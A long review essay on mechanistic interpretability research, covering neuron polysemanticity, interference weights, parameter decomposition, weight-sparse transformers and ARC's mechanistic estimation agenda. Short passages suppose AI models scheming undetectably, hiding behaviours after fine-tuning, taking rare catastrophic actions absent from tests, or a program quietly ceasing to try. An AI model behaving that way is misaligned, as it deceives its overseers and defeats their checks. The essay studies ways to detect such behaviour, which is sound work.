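The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers, including himself, misread such examples. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons for later neurons to recover, and the example became an early illustration of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

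He blames the messy late layers of InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces each one to combine unrelated concepts, at least in this network.

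Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B mainly do a single job, though many of these also respond to a few related things. He estimates that another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He also started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 could explain only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons, but that figure comes from a different model and a different standard of success. The new estimate also counts poles rather than neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

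The estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its role to related patterns. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This may be a good account of how the neuron developed, but a long enough chain of associations can link almost any two things. It also leaves the attribution problem unsettled, because if a neuron responds to both a spelling and a phrase about home repairs, its share of an answer doesn't show which of them mattered. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on a single score.

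### Testing descriptions of neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

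This result shows that most of the experts' contribution to ordinary predictions comes from a small fraction of their activations. It doesn't show that anyone can understand those activations, and the average may include large failures on a few tokens. If every token started with the same loss, an average rise of 2.9% could mean no change on 99% of tokens and almost four times the loss on the remaining 1%.

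To find out what the neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate each one and which later neurons use its output. They grouped the results into "modes", or different roles for the same neuron. Most neurons had either one mode or one that was far more important causally than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare tornado mode. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

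AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. In the first test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado but not Utah, the vague description "places in the American West" would separate the Colorado passages from most other writing, but would give the wrong prediction for Utah. A harder test would use similar passages on which the neuron does not fire.

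Even 95% accuracy can leave many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 1% of passages, and the judge is right about 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 on which the neuron fires strongly, and wrongly flag 495 others. The neuron would fire strongly on only about 16% of the flagged passages.

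In the second test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Tigges and colleagues knocked out the neuron and inserted the simulated values. This undid 73% of the rise in loss that the best possible simulation could undo. This test is better than detection because it requires the right activation strength at the right token and measures the effect on the model. But it covers only strong activations, and errors could accumulate if descriptions replaced many neurons at once.

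In the third test, a model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the description identifies something that activates the neuron, but it doesn't show that the description is complete, since text about Colorado could pass the test without revealing the tornado mode.

### What neurons write to the stream

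In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) answer three objections by examining what neurons add to the stream. They read these contributions as words using the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's technique for finding the concepts a model represents at intermediate layers.

One objection is that a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. For example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John". An automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention "John". The gate is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron adds the opposite of its output direction. A researcher who looked only at positive activations would miss this.

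Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. This is weaker than claiming that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could add one concept on one occasion and a different concept, from its other pole, on another. The weaker claim may still be enough for attributing a single answer, which depends on what each neuron contributed to that answer.

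A second objection is that representations change from layer to layer, so the same direction might mean different things in different layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers could then compare neurons from different layers without first translating between the layers.

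The third objection is that facts are distributed over many neurons. Switching neurons off largely confirmed this, since many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* applies neurons to practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. However, a neuron can be useful for detection or steering without accounting for a known share of a model's answer.

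### Weak activations and larger models

Much of the evidence that neurons are legible comes from their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well a judge could tell the texts that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on texts from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse on texts from the whole activation range. Cammarata found that weak activations mostly add related topics, so a neuron about the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

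Earlier work gives a reason not to dismiss weak activations. In 2022, researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that changing a model's activation function raised the share of neurons with a clear explanation from 35% to 60%. They also found evidence that the change hid other features by making them smaller, and that a later rescaling step restored them.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questions how far Goodfire's sparsity result extends. Tigges and colleagues had left one part of each layer untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. Counting its neurons, the test kept about 18% of active neurons, not 7.8%. inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%:

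| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. These counts make a complete explanation of even one token look impractical to read. But they don't directly measure how complicated an explanation must be, because a model needs many of the neurons for aspects of its prediction that a researcher may not be studying.

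The router may also make an expert's neurons look more selective than they are, because the expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and planned a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

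In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the Goodfire results depend on the test prompts, whereas safety researchers most need explanations of behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron's rare second mode may be unimportant on average but still matter in those situations.

Evidence from older image networks doesn't settle whether neurons are good enough units for explaining language models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons in AlexNet give less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is an old architecture, as Cammarata could object, but his own success with a retrained InceptionV1 is equally indirect evidence about language models.

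### Attributing behaviour to groups of neurons

If many neurons perform a function together, a general method has to find groups as well as individual neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B without choosing behaviours in advance. They used gradients to find the most influential neurons on each of 10 million prompts, linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and divided the resulting graph into groups they call communities.

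They then tested each community on new prompts. Knocking it out had to change the prediction substantially, and knocking out nearly all the other neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction mostly intact. One community of six neurons makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Knocking it out produced a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the original prediction. Knocking out all 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four generally active ones produced a divergence of 0.053.

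Scoring these six neurons one at a time would miss their importance. With the other neurons in the six layers switched off, removing any one of these neurons barely changed the prediction, although the group was essential. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons, which is enough to calculate a Shapley value for each neuron. Testing every subset is impossible for a community of 128 neurons, the largest size they allowed.

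The communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for communities with shuffled members. They explained the contributions of 12 or more layers on 3.3% of prompts. Most of the classified communities complete common phrases or suppress particular tokens, and only 3.7% retrieve information or carry out computations such as arithmetic. The method examines only the last position in each prompt, so it misses groups that work across several words. Shilov and colleagues caution that it may have missed other communities too, so small groups of neurons might still explain the remaining behaviour.

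## The view that explanations must be read from the weights

Neurons and learned features describe a model through its activations, which change with every input. An attribution graph for the Dallas prompt, for example, doesn't show how the model would handle a prompt about Oakland. The weights are the same for every input, so some researchers think a general explanation has to come from them. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of its work on weights compares activations to a model's thoughts, and argues that reading the activations doesn't explain the computations that produce them. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey at Goodfire are trying to split the weights of existing models into meaningful parts. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train new models with few enough connections for people to follow.

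### Why large weights can mislead

A researcher can calculate how strongly one part of a model feeds another by comparing the direction the first writes to the residual stream with the direction the second reads. This number, called a virtual weight, doesn't depend on the input, but it can be large even when the network has no use for the connection. Such connections are called interference weights. In the earlier two-neuron example, the recipe and French directions overlap, so the virtual weight from recipes to anything that reads French is about −0.7. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding interference weights was the main reason they studied attribution graphs for single prompts.

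In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder to divide its MLP into features, then calculated the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

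To tell useful weights from interference, the researchers used two measures. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average variance of a

Here a lists what the weight adds to each token's logit, and the variance is weighted by the model's probabilities. If a weight changes the logit of only one token, whose probability is p, the variance is a² × p × (1 − p). The numbers in this example are invented:

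| Connection | Added to logit | Probability of token | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "IN" to "utions" | 3 | 0.00001 | 0.000045 |
| "IN" to "E" | 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The larger weight has much less effect because the rest of the model makes "utions" so unlikely. In the real model, that weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

A weight's helpfulness is how much the model's average loss rises when researchers remove that weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Measuring helpfulness takes far more data because the same weight can help on some tokens and hurt on others.

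The size of a weight did not reliably predict either measure. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were helpful, but those from a feature for French word endings promoted Arabic script. Another feature fires on line breaks in code, but the weight into it from the line-break token is small. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and input through attention mostly cancels them. Its strongest negative weights matter more because they stop it from firing on other kinds of white space.

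Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of virtual weights while raising the loss by only 0.01, and the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. But the remaining 30% is about 100 million weights, over 30 times as many as the original model has parameters. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample had positive average helpfulness. Removing interference is therefore not enough to make even this tiny model readable. The researchers suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that describing the model in better units would take fewer connections.

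### Splitting the weights into parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for such units in the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent. It measures how far the incoming activations point along v and writes a proportional amount along u. The last term, Δ, is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't capture, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

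There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. VPD looks for one in which the model needs only a few subcomponents on any given input. A second network learns to predict the causal importance g of each subcomponent at each position, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the model normally, and use the second network to predict every g from the model's activations.
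2. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, it may be removed, weakened or left alone.
3. Run the model with these altered weights and measure the KL divergence from its normal predictions.
4. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce the divergence, with penalties for marking too many subcomponents as important or the same one too often.

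Some of the multipliers in step 2 are random. Others are adversarial, chosen by gradient ascent to do the most damage.

This test is stricter than knocking out everything outside a circuit at once, because that can hide parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part raises the score of a wrong answer by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant, but removing only the second could make the model give the wrong answer. VPD has to mark both as important. The test also discourages VPD from creating a narrow subcomponent for every training example, since the unused ones would interfere when left switched on. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use did not grow, whereas transcoders kept splitting their features as their dictionaries grew.

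They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides the embedding and unembedding, the model has 24 weight matrices, six in each layer. The decomposition used 9,972 subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position.

VPD also works on attention, which the original attribution graphs held fixed. It splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of query and key subcomponents. One pair makes several heads attend to recent words. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention, while removing others had little effect. The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, and this pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Another query subcomponent, active on verbs such as "is", directs attention to an earlier "it" or "there", though sometimes to an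 unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

The adversarial test also showed how misleading a small circuit can be. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. With only six subcomponents kept, the probability rises to 90%. These six seem to offer a simple explanation, in which one path carries the information that a princess is female and the other detects "lost" and promotes pronouns. But restoring some of the other subcomponents, selected by an adversarial search, lowered the probability to below 0.05%. A circuit trained to withstand such searches needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the search lowered the probability to 44%. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much of the research that finds circuits by knocking out everything else.

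Their own decomposition is far from exact. Running the model with only the subcomponents marked as important raised its loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the original model's loss after 8–12% of its training. Adversarial searches also did more damage the longer they ran, with the KL divergence rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. Complete resistance to these searches may be the wrong goal, because a search can exploit random interference in parts the model isn't using, but the researchers don't know how much resistance to require.

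They also tested whether they could edit the model by hand. They changed a subcomponent that responds to the eyes of emoticons so that it promotes "o", and the model then predicted surprised faces. They had picked an easy case, though, and a standard fine-tuning method with 947 training examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit.

The main gap for general attribution is in how the subcomponents interact. The subcomponents are the same for every input, but Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradients on one prompt at a time to estimate how much each influences the others. As with attribution patching, these estimates can be wrong when part of the network is saturated. Turner and colleagues also expect interference weights between subcomponents.

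### Training models with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) trains transformers on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, and it keeps fewer as training goes on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this method a straightforward way to avoid interference weights, but says it has "a terrible cost" in training.

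The researchers tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average value over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model with a similar loss.

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark. The main parts of the circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 it uses, so Gao and colleagues are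 optimistic that people could understand the circuit without data from a chosen task.

A circuit for closing nested lists was harder to isolate because its parts have about 1,500 connections. It measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model use too few closing brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

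At a fixed model size, sparser models, which have fewer non-zero weights, had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights without choosing a task. They removed a weight, had a language model write a rule for where the predictions changed, and tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. Rules passed reliably for 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled from a weight-sparse model by Gao and colleagues, but for only 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary model. Even the rules that passed only describe when a weight matters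 and don't explain what it computes.

Small circuits in sparse models may also misrepresent the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the method on models trained on simple stories. In one nonsense task, the model had to continue a sentence with "when" if it mentioned a girl's name and "is" if it mentioned a boy's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. In a circuit for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she", one head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the full model the same head focused on the name.

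Gao and colleagues had shown that removing their circuits badly damaged performance. This suggests that the model uses those parts, but not that the parts work the same way when everything else is removed. Drori's circuits may be less faithful than Gao's because Drori replaced activations with zeros instead of averages. A researcher replied that similar problems had appeared in work on parameter decomposition, and recommended adversarial knockouts.

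### The case for complete understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao argues that behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model is scheming, and that a deep understanding of why a safety method works should help researchers predict when it will fail on future models. Gao also sees measurable progress. Wang and colleagues needed 26 whole attention heads to explain how GPT-2 completes the gift sentences, whereas sparse models handle tasks that Gao considers roughly as complex with about six neurons and attention channels. The comparison is less direct, however, because the sparse models were built to be readable.

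One measure Gao wants researchers to improve on is based on causal scrubbing, a test introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. An explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable, so the test swaps them and checks whether the behaviour is preserved. If a neuron only distinguishes double from single quotation marks, swapping its value for one double mark with its value for another should preserve the behaviour. If a neuron is irrelevant, replacing its value with one from any other text should also preserve the behaviour. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits met the first condition only on some tasks, and that the second was much harder to meet than their test with averages.

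Gao writes that the strongest measures researchers can devise give every existing method "a score of precisely zero", so researchers have to use weaker measures for now. Gao takes this as a reason to value rigour more, not to abandon the goal. The small circuits found so far are therefore evidence of progress only on the weaker tests.

A reader replied under the essay that people seem unable to fully understand AI systems, because the systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since a person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes the answer wrong. Strong but imperfect arguments might be enough, but the reader thinks even those are hard to build because of self-repair, in which later parts of the model make up for a part that was knocked out. The reader still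 wants the research to continue, partly because its methods may be more likely to work on very different future systems.

General feature attribution doesn't require one person to understand a whole model, since software could calculate the shares and people could look up the ones they need. But those shares could still be wrong if some hidden structure was overlooked.

### Distance from the largest models

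None of these methods is close to working on frontier models. The 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is about a thousandth the size of Chinchilla, which Kramár and colleagues discussed in their work on attribution patching. Turner and colleagues found that calculating the helpfulness of every weight took too much computation even in their one-layer model, and they say their measures do not scale well to frontier models.

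Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because the chips used for AI are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them readable. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, but think training frontier models this way is infeasible.

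They have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. To save compute, they suggest building a sparse model for only a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly propose decomposing a model on only part of its data. Either approach would take less compute, but the explanation would again cover only the inputs someone had chosen.

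## The view that an explanation must predict without running the model

Researchers who split up a model's weights still have to run the model to find out how often it does something. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, thinks a good explanation of why a model behaves as it does would let someone calculate from its structure, without running it, how often it gives a correct or dangerous answer. The main advocates of this view are Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, and Jacob Hilton, its vice-president of research.

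In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano compares neural networks with other systems that people study by experiment. If simulated billiard balls favour one side of the table, physicists can eventually explain why with calculations that roughly match the simulation. Number theorists can likewise explain how often random numbers are prime. But someone who gives GPT-5.6 a set of random maths problems can only count how many it solves, because nobody knows how to derive the success rate from the weights.

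By this standard, knockouts also only record behaviour. A researcher who averages an attention head's effect over 200 prompts has measured it on those prompts, and has to assume that the effect is similar on others.

### Deduction instead of sampling

ARC uses the term "mechanistic estimate" for a figure deduced from a model's structure. It has also called the reasoning behind such an estimate a "heuristic explanation", because that reasoning can rest on plausible but unproven assumptions, such as that two events are independent.

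The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of what this could achieve. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 1 in 10¹⁸, so random testing would take about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

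ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer offers a working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour you have seen. Suppose a function of 20 bits outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. The usual estimate of its average output would be 1. A mechanistic estimator that started from an estimate of 0 and had no information about structure connecting the inputs would count only those 100 cases among the roughly one million possible inputs, and give an estimate of about 0.0001. It could raise its estimate to 1 only if it had a reason why the function always outputs 1. This protects against a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, though it seems perverse for an ordinary function.

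### A small example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)

y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

The inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. To estimate the average of y without running the network:

1. Find the statistics of the two weighted sums. Each has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. They are also independent, because their covariance is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.
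2. Apply ReLU. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average after ReLU is 0.399σ. So h₁ and h₂ each have mean 0.399, and their variance works out at 0.341.
3. Subtract. The difference h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, which is a standard deviation of 0.826.
4. Treat this difference as another bell curve and apply ReLU again. The estimate for y is 0.399 × 0.826 = 0.329.

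The true average is 0.282. The error comes from step 4, because h₁ − h₂ is exactly zero a quarter of the time, which never happens with a bell curve. Mean and variance are the first two of the statistics called cumulants, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. Correcting for the fourth cumulant improves the estimate to 0.313. The approximation is usually much better in a wide network with random weights, where each neuron adds up many inputs.

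ARC scores such estimates against sampling, or running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. The expected squared error of sampling is the variance of the output divided by the number of runs. The variance of y is 0.261 and the squared error of the first estimate is 0.0022, so sampling would need about 117 runs to match that error on average. A method could be accurate on one network by chance, so ARC averages the squared error over many networks and compares the methods at equal compute.

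ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any kind of network, some mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as sampling in this comparison. The estimator may use an explanation of the network's structure that is at most about as long as the list of the network's weights. It has to use the same explanation for many randomly chosen questions, because an explanation written for a single question could just contain the answer. A more practical version of the conjecture adds that finding the explanation takes at most about as much computation as training the network.

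### Results on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate version of this calculation to networks with random weights. The paper proves that at any fixed depth, if the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough, its best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the paper also tests ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four it was 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, it did worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

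These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time the method often loses to sampling, which ARC attributes to code that nobody has optimised.

The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much compute as 5,695 runs of a four-layer network, it estimated the probabilities of events that happen about once in 570,000 runs, with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same compute would usually produce no such event. This matters to ARC because a catastrophic action might be too rare to appear in any test.

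Depth is a problem because each layer mixes the same neurons again, which creates correlations that the estimator has to track. According to AIcrowd's *Algorithm Ideas*, tracking only each neuron's mean and variance in a network with eight layers of 256 neurons takes about as much compute as running the network three times, while tracking every correlation between pairs takes as much as nearly 400 runs. ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts research competitions, set up a contest to find better methods. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* says the contest's second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closed in October 2026.

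Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), report that related methods roughly match or beat sampling on several other random problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logical formula has. The methods have had less success with the permanent of a random matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant.

None of these problems involves anything a network has learned. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the present method has no way to identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes random networks as the "base case" of something like a proof by induction, in which the missing step is a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

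An earlier test on trained models was less encouraging. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton described experiments on language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals estimated the probabilities of rare outputs better than plain sampling, but worse than importance sampling, which picks inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that choice.

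### AlgZoo

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center published *AlgZoo*, a set of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. *AlgZoo* focuses on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The model for lists of two numbers has 10 parameters and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the model computes a weighted difference of the two numbers. In most regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the weights differ in size by about 1 part in 2,048, so the model can go wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. From this the researchers calculated an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

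ARC also checked whether the explanation amounts to full understanding, using a method called surprise accounting. This method adds how unlikely the explanation's facts were to whatever remains surprising about the result. Each fact with a 50% chance of being true adds one bit. The total was 40 bits, with 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between factors and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC counts an explanation as complete if its total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the model, and thinks 40 is plausibly low enough.

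ARC also more or less understands a model with 32 parameters, but not one with 432 parameters. The larger model handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers found one neuron that tracks the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that was right 99% of the time, but they couldn't match most of the trained model's 16 neurons to neurons in their own version. They had found a plausible algorithm and some of the parts that carry it out, which is roughly what a circuit analysis provides, but they still couldn't derive the trained model's 95.3% accuracy.

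In the discussion of Christiano's post, ARC said that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be a huge milestone. A commenter reported calculating the 432-parameter model's exact accuracy from its weights, but had kept the code private.

### Why not proofs

Before the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted sampling as its benchmark, it supported research on proofs. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues published *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* in 2024. A researcher can prove how accurate a small model is by checking every possible input. A compact proof uses knowledge of the model's mechanism to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less work. A shorter proof or a stronger guarantee indicates that this knowledge is more useful. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the organization's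 aim as combining mechanistic interpretability with this kind of formal verification.

ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which could raise or lower the result by 0.01. A proof has to allow for an error of 1, in case all the effects push the same way. A heuristic argument can treat them as independent, in which case they mostly cancel and the expected error is about 0.1. If the effects turned out to be coordinated, the heuristic argument would be badly wrong, and ARC would then look for the structure that coordinates them.

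### Christiano's two bets

Christiano writes that ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. For example, a random function with 20 bits of input and 5 bits of output has less than a 1 in 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ chance of never outputting 00000. If a circuit never outputs 00000, presumably something in its structure explains why, such as a last output bit that is always 1. Christiano thinks this bet is very likely to be right.

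Even if there is a reason for a network's behavior, it may be impossible to find in the finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that people learn no more from reading it than from running it. Winer says ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms.

The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have both found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour in neural networks, so Christiano hopes that it can find the explanations too. He puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

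AlgZoo bears on the second bet. Its 432-parameter model is easy to train, but people who worked on it for a long time have failed to explain it. They worked mostly by hand, however, and the bet is about an automatic search that nobody has built yet. Winer concedes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning learned structure into a better estimate, and writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

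### Explanations that people can't read

ARC expects its explanations to be as large as the networks themselves and possibly just as incomprehensible. Software would read them, so they wouldn't need to name features or assign shares to them. For a chess program, ARC wants an estimate of how often it wins from a given position, using less compute than playing the games would take. If the program stopped trying to win in certain positions, the estimate for those positions would fall, but the output would contain no statement that the program had stopped trying.

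This makes ARC's approach more useful as a test of general feature attribution than as a way of doing it. If certain features account for a behaviour, someone should be able to use them to calculate how often it will occur on new inputs. An attribution graph can't pass this test, because it covers only one prompt.

### Objections from people who worked at ARC

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC, posted a critique of its agenda under Hilton's overview of ARC's research. Hilton called it probably the best critique of the agenda since work on heuristic explanations began. Vaintrob objected that ARC had based its whole plan on one kind of explanation, in which researchers assume that things are independent unless they find a reason otherwise, without evidence that this kind suits neural networks. He compared this to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to base all of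 physics on cellular automata, which are interesting but not necessarily the foundation of physics.

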